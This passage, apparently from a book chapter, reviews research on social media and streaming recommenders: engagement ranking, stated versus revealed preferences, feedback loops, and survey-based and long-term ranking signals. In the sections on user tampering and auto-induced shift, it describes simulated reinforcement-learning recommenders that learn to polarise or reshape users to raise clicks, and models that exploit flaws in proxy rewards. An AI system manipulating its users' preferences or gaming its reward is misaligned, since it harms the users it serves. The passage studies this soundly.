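Researchers can also ask users about the posts in their own feeds. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 American Twitter users this way in February 2023. A feed full of angry tweets may only mean that its owner follows angry people, so the researchers compared two feeds for each person. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed.

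Participants then saw the tweets from both feeds in random order. For each one, they said which emotions they thought the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also answered questions about its leaning and its hostility towards the other side.

The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the chronological feed. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers varied in the chronological feed.

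| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Of the political tweets that the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. The figures for hostility towards opponents were 46% and 38%.

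The last row of the table matters most for choosing a target. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. Yet participants preferred the algorithm's tweets only slightly overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. If time spent were a good measure of what people want, they should have clearly preferred the algorithm's tweets. Both differences are small, so the results are stronger evidence that the extra engagement brought little extra approval than that users disliked the algorithm's choices.

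Readers felt slightly happier with the algorithm, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because they thought a pleasant feed would bring them back.

The team then built a third feed for each person from the same tweets, choosing the ten that person had most wanted to see. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's. But nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while the share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. Twitter's algorithm had shown people more tweets from the other side than the chronological feed did (16% of political tweets, compared with 11%).

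Ranking by stated preference may therefore give people a more pleasant feed that agrees with them more often. The test could not settle this, because only about twenty tweets per person were available to rank and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and did not increase people's exposure to their own side.

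The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The researchers measured feelings immediately after each tweet, and those feelings may not last. Readers might also see hostility where there is none, but labels from the language model GPT-4 gave similar results.

Another audit of the same platform seems to support the opposite conclusion. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, had 243 people use only the algorithmic feed for one week and only the chronological feed for another, in random order. The algorithm showed them less news, but the news came from less extreme and slightly more reliable sources, and fewer of those sources matched the user's politics. Participants' opinions of the platform hardly changed.

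The two results are compatible. Wang's team rated the news sources that tweets linked to, whereas Milli's team had people judge the tweets themselves. An angry tweet about a politician may link to a respectable newspaper or to nothing at all. The audits also took place several months apart, while Twitter was changing quickly under its new owner. Together, the results suggest that the algorithm favoured angry posts more than it favoured extreme news outlets.

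### Users' values and X's feed

Milli's team asked whether people wanted particular tweets, while Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked about people's values in general. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and political party. They measured participants' values using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scale, which covers 19 values such as tradition, caring and protecting nature.

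A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post by a followed account more likely to reach X's algorithmically ranked "For You" feed. For each user, they correlated the ranking of the 19 values by importance to that user with their ranking by how strongly the algorithm promoted them.

People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The average correlation between users' values and X's algorithmic promotion of posts from those accounts was −0.15. At −0.15, roughly 45% of pairs of values are in the same order in both lists, compared with 50% by chance and about 60% at 0.30. The algorithm therefore worked slightly against users' values, but was far from showing them the opposite of what they believed in.

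| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| The same, in a repeat of the study | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Posts users reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Posts users liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Posts users replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

The difference between the parties appeared in both studies, but the negative result for Republicans appeared in only one. Participants from both parties also overestimated how well the algorithm matched their values.

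Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain much of this. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to posts to argue. In 2023, X's published weights counted a predicted reply 27 times as much as a predicted like. Replies made up 6.8% of the recorded reactions, but at those weights they would have contributed about twice as much to the score as all the other reactions combined, if those had all been likes. A Democrat who argues with conservative posts could then see more of them and argue more.

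This explanation is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is thin. The researchers recorded 961 reactions with labelled values from 149 people, but only about 65 of those reactions were replies. They did not test the effect of changing people's replies or X's weights, and they say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

The difference between the parties could also have a simpler cause. The algorithm promoted posts about tradition, security and following rules, and demoted posts about caring and protecting nature. If Republicans care more about the first group of values and Democrats about the second, the same promotion would suit Republicans better even without angry replies.

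Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave some support for the role of replies when he responded to the study in August 2026. He said that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait, meaning posts designed to provoke anger. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he said that X had increased the weight of replies to friends' posts the month before, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He was well placed to know, but he gave no data. X had replaced its ranker since the study, so the correlations describe an older system.

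In the study's figures, likes and reposts went mainly to posts that matched users' values. Stanford's online summary of the study, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, therefore goes too far in saying that users engage more with content they disagree with than with content they find palatable.

### Which preference should count?

Kleinberg and his co-authors assume in their model that the reflective self's wishes are what the person really wants. Many economists would start from the opposite assumption. Survey answers may not predict what people do and may reflect what they think the researcher wants to hear, while choices at least have consequences for the person who makes them.

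Surveys about news are especially prone to answers meant to look good, because most people know they ought to prefer accurate reporting to gossip. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to reduce this pressure by having 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 design a feed for an imaginary person. The participants put accuracy and diversity first but also made room for posts the person would find entertaining or relevant. The study cannot show how common the gap is, because the researchers deliberately left out people whose stated and revealed preferences agreed.

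A larger experiment gives evidence for both sides. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) trained one model to predict which articles people would actually want to read and another to predict which they would ideally want to read. They gave 6,488 people one recommendation each, chosen by one of the models or at random. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have chosen different articles. Apart from the first row, the figures are average ratings on a seven-point scale.

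| Response | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

A company that counted clicks or asked people whether they had enjoyed the article would choose the first model. The second model did better on questions about benefit, and people were willing to pay more for its recommendations and slightly more inclined to use the service again. What users say they want therefore depends partly on the question they are asked. People may also feel that they should report more benefit from an article of personal finance tips than from one about a paternity scandal, both of which were in the experiment.

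Even the "actual" preferences came from a survey question, so the experiment compared two kinds of stated preference. It also measured the effects of one article, not months of use. Still, the results make it hard to argue that clicks capture everything people care about.

Reflection does not always make people more open-minded. In the Twitter audit, people's considered answers favoured their own political side. Racial bias showed a different pattern in *Automating Automaticity*, a study of two Facebook algorithms by Agan, Davenport and colleagues. The News Feed, where people react to posts fairly automatically, was less likely to show white users posts by their Black friends. The study found no such bias in Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately. People may still prefer their own party on reflection, whereas many would reject a racial bias if they noticed it.

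A recommender can also follow stated preferences too literally. If Netflix recommended documentaries to a member every evening because she had given them five stars, it would be wrongly assuming that she always wants to watch what she rates highly. That would be as bad a mistake as an engagement ranker treating a user's angry reply to a post as a sign that the user wants more posts like it.

None of this evidence supports ignoring engagement. In Khambatta's experiment, both models' recommendations did better than random ones on every measure, including whether people felt better off. Reposts on X matched users' values fairly well. A platform could use a modest number of survey answers to learn which reactions indicate value for which kinds of content, then apply this to the far larger record of behaviour. The surveys would have to continue, because the meaning of a reaction can change. For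 example, when Twitter began to play videos automatically, watching one became weaker evidence that the user had wanted to see it.

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) have tested ranking directly by users' stated values, but this approach could also narrow what people see. Epstein told 404 Media that a feed containing only posts that match a person's values would be "a very scary and dark reality", though he suspects that many people want to see a variety of views. Questions about individual posts may not reveal that wish, because someone can answer "no" to each post from the other side and still want some of them in their feed.

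## Feedback loops between rankings, users and authors

Surveys and click logs record what people want at one moment, under one ranking. That ranking can affect what they watch next, what they come to like and what authors make. The resulting behavior becomes training data for the next ranker, so a small early difference can grow.

### Retraining on the ranker's own results

Suppose a site has two equally good songs and 1,000 visitors a day, and puts the song with more clicks so far on top. Every visitor looks at the top song, 40% also look at the second, and 10% of those who look at a song click on it. By chance, song A starts with 11 clicks and song B with 10. From then on, A gets 100 clicks a day and B gets 40.

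| Time | A's clicks | B's clicks | A's share | A's share if the site shows only the top song |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 | 10 | 52% | 52% |
| After 1 day | 111 | 50 | 69% | 92% |
| After 10 days | 1,011 | 410 | 71% | 99% |
| After 100 days | 10,011 | 4,010 | 71% | 99.9% |

A ranker trained on these clicks would score A far above B, and more data would reinforce the mistake. Propensity weighting fixes the first case, because 40 clicks divided by 0.4 is 100, but not the case in the last column, where B gets no new clicks to weight.

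Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this loop in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. Each round added ten new items, and each of 100 users chose one item they had not already consumed. Their choice depended on how much they expected to like the item and on its position. An item in second place carried 57% of the weight it would have carried in first, and an item in tenth place carried 16%. Users' tastes stayed fixed, so changing tastes could not explain any increase in the similarity of their choices.

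The simulation compared four kinds of recommender, including matrix factorisation and a plain popularity list, with random recommendations and with an ideal system based on everyone's true tastes. To measure uniformity, Chaney and her co-authors paired each user with the most similar user according to the recommender and calculated the overlap between their choices, as Voorhees did for pairs of assessors. If two users have chosen 50 items each, 20 of them in common, they share 20 of 80 different items, or 25%.

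When the researchers trained the recommenders only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal system, then drifted back. When they retrained after every round, all four recommenders made users more alike than the ideal system did, by a growing margin and with no extra benefit to users. The users who lost the most benefit compared with the ideal system tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their neighbour's. In a preliminary test, weighting the data made users less alike and better off.

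The simulation leaves out much of what recommenders are for. On average, simulated users already knew 98% of an item's value before choosing it, whereas real people have never heard of most of the songs or films on a site. A recommender that introduces them to new ones may be worth having even if it makes their choices somewhat more alike.

### Eight copies of one music market

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) designed an experiment to approximate rerunning the history of a hit song to see whether it would succeed again. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, they recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to hear, rate and download. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, and the researchers used this group's downloads as a measure of each song's quality.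 The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads.

In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw them in a single column, ranked from most to least downloaded. Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that chose independently, and the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

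Salganik and his co-authors attribute the difference between the experiments to stronger social influence. Position bias probably contributed too, because the second experiment put popular songs where people would see them first.

False popularity does not always last. *Culling the Herd*, the film rental experiment, found that a false count of likes did not build on itself. In *Leading the Herd astray*, researchers inverted the popularity ranking in another online music market, with 12,207 participants. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but this did not hold for the market as a whole. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* offers a possible explanation. If enough people ignore the crowd and choose the better option, their choices encourage others to do the same, until the better option takes the lead. This can only happen if people can still find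 the better option, so a recommender that drops unpopular items at the candidate stage prevents recovery.

### Why a recommender could gain by changing its users

The simulation and the worked example both kept people's tastes fixed. But recommendations may change tastes, and a system that optimizes for long-term engagement could increase engagement by changing them. Such systems usually use reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximize total reward over a series of actions, even if some of those actions bring little reward by themselves.

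*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a small simulation in which a recommender offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for the other two kinds. Right-wing articles make her more partisan, which raises her chance of clicking on left-wing articles to a maximum of 75%.

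Suppose ten right-wing articles are enough to reach that maximum. The recommender then has two obvious plans:

- Show left-wing articles throughout, for an expected 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks.
- Show ten right-wing articles first and then 20 left-wing ones, for an expected 10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.75 = 16 clicks.

The trained system learned a version of the second plan. It spent roughly the first quarter of the series working out the user's politics. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter and left-wing articles in the second half, and did the reverse with right-wing users. It followed the existing preferences of centrists, whose tastes it could not usefully change.

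Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, a system exploits tampering if it makes at least one recommendation it would not have learned to make in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences.

The tampering brought little benefit, since a crude alternative that recommended the first ten articles at random and then kept to whichever source had done best achieved a similar total. Yet the learning algorithm arrived at the polarising plan each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. They had built the polarising effect into the simulation, based on studies in which exposure to opposing views hardened people's opinions. The result therefore shows that a system can discover and use such an effect if it exists, but not how strong the effect is in real people.

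Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that rewarding the system only for the next click may not prevent this. A system that predicts clicks can raise its accuracy by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. It can make them easier to predict by changing what they like or by driving away the ones it predicts badly.

Krueger and his co-authors tested population-based training, which trains many versions of a system side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A version that happens to make its users more predictable scores well and gets copied, even though no version planned ahead. In a simulated news service, the method raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among systems with accuracy above 60%, it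 caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. A company that runs long A/B tests and keeps the ranker with the most engagement could unintentionally be selecting rankers in a similar way.

The proposed remedy was to rotate the versions among different groups of users, so that no version benefits from changes it has caused. This worked in very simple tests but not in the simulated news service.

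### Estimating and penalising the shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that designers check for such changes before they release a new recommender. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a model on records of what people were offered and what they chose. The model estimates each person's current preferences and uses them to predict her next choice.
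2. Let the new recommender make suggestions to the model instead of to real people. Add each simulated choice to the person's history and repeat.
3. Compare the resulting preferences with two benchmarks: the preferences she started with, and those she would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The second benchmark stands in for natural change.

The same comparison can be used in training, by rewarding the recommender for how well the items it chooses suit the person's current preferences and the two benchmark sets of preferences. If it turned a fan of cookery videos into a fan of conspiracy videos, she might watch many of them, but they would score badly by her original preferences.

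| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Recommender that seeks the next click | Recommender that plans ahead | Planning recommender with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but the chosen items had slightly negative value when judged by users' original preferences. The penalty made that value positive but reduced the planning system's engagement by 30%, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight but few companies would.

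These figures come from a recommender trained directly on the simulated users. One trained on a model learned from their records did almost as well, which matters because a company could not safely train one directly on real people. But the users were simulated, and the researchers had designed them to choose more predictably when they held certain preferences, so that a system would benefit from pushing them toward those preferences. With real users, nobody can check the estimates against their true preferences. The penalty can also discourage changes that people would welcome, such as learning to enjoy opera.

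### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a real feed changes people's views. In an experiment in the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American X users to keep to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. The table gives the changes in percentage points, compared with people who kept their old feed.

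| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that matter to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how they felt about the two parties.

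Gauthier and colleagues suggest that new follows explain the difference. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and cut the share of posts from news organisations from 27% to 11%. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so these activists still appear after the algorithm is switched off. In a small subsample, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts at the end than those of people who had never left the chronological feed.

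This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not switch the algorithmic feed on and then off for the same people. The press summary, Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), therefore overstates the result in saying that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed. People who had chosen the chronological feed may be easier to influence for some other reason. Adjusting for differences such as age and education did not remove the contrast, but the researchers could not rule out differences in personality. The effects also seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

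The new follows could also explain an earlier result. During the 2020 American election, a large study run with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed and found no detectable change in their political attitudes. If the algorithm had already influenced whom they followed, their chronological feed would still have reflected that influence. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raise a different problem with the study in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*. Facebook had temporarily changed its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, so the study did not compare the chronological feed with Facebook's usual one.

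The X experiment shows that a ranking can change opinions, but not that the ranker benefited from the change or had learned to cause it. The evidence for those two claims still comes from simulations.

### Radicalisation on YouTube

Most research has not supported the long-standing criticism that YouTube leads ordinary viewers to extremist videos one recommendation at a time. In *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation*, a review of the evidence, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) call it a common misperception that algorithms are largely responsible for people's exposure to problematic content. David Rothschild, who co-wrote the review, said in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that people who come to YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites are "very, very rare". Gauthier and colleagues also note that earlier studies of YouTube and Google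 Search found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see only what they already agree with.

Some audits of YouTube use automated accounts that watch chosen videos and record what the site recommends next. Researchers can give two accounts the same viewing history except for one video, then compare their recommendations to see what difference that video makes. But an account programmed to click on every recommendation does not show how many people would do so.

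Other audits record real people's browsing, which can show how many of them reach extremist videos and whether they came from a recommendation, a subscription or a link on another site. These records cannot show what the same people would have watched with a different recommender. They may also miss the effect of older recommendations. If a recommendation led someone to subscribe to a channel a year ago, their visits today count as their own choice, much as the follows in the X experiment would.

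The date of an audit matters too, because YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019 and later audits test the changed system. The evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that YouTube routinely turns casual viewers into extremists. It is much weaker on whether recommendations draw a small fraction of viewers into extremism. Such a group would barely affect an average but could still include many people on a site of YouTube's size.

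In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Garrett (2026) combined two large panel surveys of Americans, one about the 2020 election and one about Covid-19, with records of participants' online activity. Use of YouTube, Facebook, Twitter or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. He measured use of each platform as a whole, so the result does not isolate the effect of recommendations.

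### Authors adapt to the score

A ranking can change what people see even if it doesn't change what they want, because authors notice which posts do well and adjust what they make. Economists and computer scientists model this as a game in which each author chooses what to make and the ranker divides the audience among them.

Take two authors who can each write calm or provocative posts, on a platform whose score favours provocation. The table shows how many readers one of them gets:

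| | The other author is calm | The other author is provocative |
|---|---|---|
| She writes calm posts | 500 | 200 |
| She writes provocative posts | 700 | 400 |

Suppose each of two authors gains 200 readers by being provocative, whatever the other does. Both therefore end up provocative with 400 readers each, although they would have had 500 each if both had stayed calm. The other 200 readers leave because they are tired of provocative writing.

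Competition can also add variety. Suppose 70 viewers want comedy and 30 want jazz. Two authors will both make comedy, because splitting 70 viewers gets each of them 35, more than the 30 who want jazz. A third would get only about 23 viewers from comedy, so she does better with jazz. But this works only if the recommender can find the jazz fans. If it shows everyone the same popular list, the third author has no reason to make jazz.

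Some real authors behave like the players in these games. Publishers and political parties told Facebook that its 2018 ranking change pushed them towards more divisive posts, and X now labels posts that fish for replies. Companies that run recommenders may adapt too. Chaney and colleagues point out that Netflix and Amazon use data on what customers watch to decide what to produce, so a recommender can affect which programmes exist as well as which ones people see first.

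Clementson (2026) builds a broader argument on this in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*. He argues that by rewarding some messages and showing people what spreads, ranking gradually changes what is available to everyone. A feed could then do harm over several years even if experiments lasting a few months find that it hardly changes anyone's beliefs.

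Clementson identifies a gap in the experiments, though the article is a commentary and does not measure the effect. When researchers give some users a chronological feed and others an algorithmic one, both groups read posts by authors who have spent years learning which posts the algorithm ranks highly. Any harm from this shared supply of posts affects both groups equally, so comparing them cannot reveal it. Comparing a platform before and after a ranking change could capture that harm, but could not separate it from the effects of changes in the news. A better test would randomly assign whole communities of authors and readers to different rankings and compare what people in each community go on to post.

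## Ranking by other signals than engagement

If authors write for the score, a platform can influence what they write by changing what the score measures. Most platforms already rank by more than engagement. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, says in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024) that probably nobody has ranked by engagement alone since 2014 or 2015.

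Stray and his co-authors held a one-day workshop at which 18 people, most of them from large platforms, compared their experimental results. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) sets out what the participants agreed on. Companies seldom publish such experiments, so the paper relies heavily on leaked Facebook documents and on the participants' accounts, which outsiders cannot check.

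### Training on survey answers

Platforms can ask viewers whether they liked a video, but few will answer. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those questions get a click, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). That is at most one answer per 10,000 views.

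Like YouTube, other platforms therefore train a model to predict the missing answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook does this for short videos. Each day, Facebook asks a random sample of viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they just saw matches their interests. Meta weights the answers to correct for people who don't respond, converts them to yes or no, and trains a small model on them. The model's inputs include the main ranker's predictions, such as the chance of a like, so it learns which combinations of predicted reactions go with a good match.

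| Measure | Meta's earlier rule of thumb | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Real matches that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Viewers still rate more than a third of the videos the new model picks out as poor matches. Meta uses the model's predictions to make modest adjustments to videos' final scores and to find candidate videos. In an A/B test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The better ratings are unsurprising, since Meta had trained the model on the same survey. The rise in engagement is more informative because it suggests that using survey answers in ranking need not reduce activity.

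Another team at Meta looked for a survey question that would predict whether people come back. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked users in 18 countries how likely they were to return to the platform to see more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answers to a model of next-day visits raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Adding answers about whether the video was worth their time or matched their interests made no significant difference.

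The team then trained a model to predict the answer for every user and video. If p is the predicted chance that she would say she was likely to return, the ranker changes the video's score as follows:

- if p is above 0.76, it adds a fixed bonus, α
- if p is below 0.38, it subtracts β × (0.38 − p)
- otherwise it leaves the score alone

Suppose α is 0.1, β is 0.5 and three videos each start with a score of 1. A video with a p of 0.8 rises to 1.1, one with a p of 0.5 stays at 1, and one with a p of 0.1 falls to 0.86. Middle values of p leave the score unchanged so that uncertain predictions don't affect the order.

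In a 14-day test, "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6% and reported content by 1.36%. Sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large, so the evidence for this gain is much weaker than the evidence for the reduction in unwanted posts.

The choice of survey question matters more than you would think from these small numbers. The company wants to know whether a viewer will return, but asking her whether a video was worth her time comes closer to her own judgement of it. A company that chose its question by how well the answers predicted visits would discard the one about whether the video was worth her time.

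Survey answers are also much scarcer than data on what people watch, so a single network trained on both learns little from the answers. Kuaishou trains a separate, small network on pairs of videos with better and worse answers, using the same logistic loss as RankNet. A further loss, adapted from a method for training language models on people's choices, pushes the main ranker towards the same preferences. In a week-long test in two parts of the app, survey satisfaction rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and watch time by 0.6% and 0.5%. But Kuaishou asks only after a viewer has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so it collects few opinions about videos that people skip at once.

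Predictions of individual users' answers remain weak. One platform at the 2024 workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained only about 4% of the variation. The wording of a question also changes the answers. People rate almost everything 4 or 5 on whether it was "worth your time", so YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" through three grades of good to "absolutely outstanding".

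A platform can also try different survey questions until the answers to an innocuous one justify demoting content it already wanted to demote, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. Former Facebook employees have said that Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Demoting misinformation may be sensible, but answers to a question chosen that way are weak evidence that users asked for it.

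### Rewards that arrive weeks later

Surveys record an opinion minutes after a video, but Netflix wants to know whether its recommendations keep members satisfied enough to stay subscribed. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) calls it impractical to optimise for retention alone. A member sees many recommendations between renewals, so her decision to stay gives almost no information about any one of them. She may also cancel for reasons unrelated to the recommendations, such as the price or a busy month at work.

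Netflix gives each recommendation a proxy reward based on how the member responded, such as playing a series, finishing it and giving it a thumbs-up. These reactions can take weeks. If Netflix waited for all of them, its ranker would always be out of date and would do particularly badly with new titles, so it predicts the missing reactions from the ones it has already seen.

Suppose the reward is 1 for finishing a series plus 0.5 for a thumbs-up. A day after the recommendation, a member has watched two episodes, and a model estimates a 60% chance that she will finish the series and a 20% chance that she will give it a thumbs-up. The provisional reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. If she finishes the series three weeks later, the first term becomes 1.

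*Impatient Bandits* (2025) applies the same idea to choosing which unfamiliar content to try on users. Its model estimates each item's eventual reward and revises the estimate as evidence comes in. In an A/B test on a recommender with hundreds of millions of users, this did better than relying on short-term proxies or waiting for the full reward.

Proxy rewards can still mislead. Pan and colleagues report that a better model often scores higher on the proxy reward in offline tests but doesn't improve Netflix's long-term measures in an A/B test, or even lowers them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, since a stronger model is also better at exploiting flaws in the reward. Netflix responds by revising the reward and testing again.

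*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Netflix ranker that is built on a language model and takes a member's viewing history as text. Its training loss gives more weight to examples that Netflix's reward signals associate with long-term value. The ranker beat the existing one in a large A/B test, but the test replaced the whole model, so it does not show how much the rewards contributed.

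Retention has one advantage over viewing time as a goal. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to return, so return visits are better evidence of value than long ones. But people also keep using a site because their friends are there, and some subscribers forget to cancel.

### Quality scores and short experiments

A quality score rates an item without regard to who is looking at it. It might be the probability that a post is clickbait, as estimated by a model trained on paid raters' labels. Platforms add such scores to the weighted sum, usually as penalties. Many participants in the 2024 workshop had found that low-quality posts attract more engagement, so a penalty tends to cost activity at first. Over a longer period, the effect can reverse:

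| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some of its quality terms, including clickbait, for a random group | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in a comparison group after three months |
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent higher after a year |

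In each case, a company that stopped at the early result would have kept the worse version. Ravi Iyer, who worked on these problems at Meta, told Hendrix it is hard to persuade colleagues that something bad for their current metrics will be good in two years.

Such reversals are uncommon among product changes in general. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later workshop with 26 experts, including staff from 15 platforms. Most participants thought that short and long tests usually point in the same direction, and that published work exaggerates the exceptions because they are interesting. The exceptions they named included changes to content quality, pricing, and aggressive monetization in games.

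Netflix has the best published evidence on ordinary changes. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts from the first 14 days of 200 Netflix A/B tests with the effects measured on day 63. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but the forecasts identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that were clearly beneficial by day 63. Overall agreement is probably high because many tests find no clear effect at either point.

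Ranking changes are particularly slow to affect how often people visit. Participants in the later workshop said that on social media, a ranking change takes about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size along a simple exponential curve, a two-week test measures only 28% of it. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting this smaller effect takes about 13 times as many users as detecting the full one.

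Companies could try to avoid the wait by studying which early behaviours go with staying for years, but these correlations can be misleading because people with plenty of free time both click more and stay longer, whatever the ranker does. A 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora showed that estimates from ordinary usage records were often wrong, and some had the wrong sign.

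Quality scores also require someone to decide what counts as quality. Few readers will object to less clickbait, but if a company penalizes "sensational" news, its raters and classifiers influence which political coverage people see. Ranking by engagement also involves such choices. A quality score makes them explicit, but the public can examine them only if the company publishes its definitions.

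### Buttons and requests

Users can make some of these choices themselves through controls such as "not interested" buttons, muted words and settings that switch off ranking. On most platforms in the 2024 workshop, no more than a few percent of people used any control other than following accounts.

Defaults strongly affect which settings people end up with. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people hid like counts on posts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. Low use of a control is therefore poor evidence that people are happy with the default.

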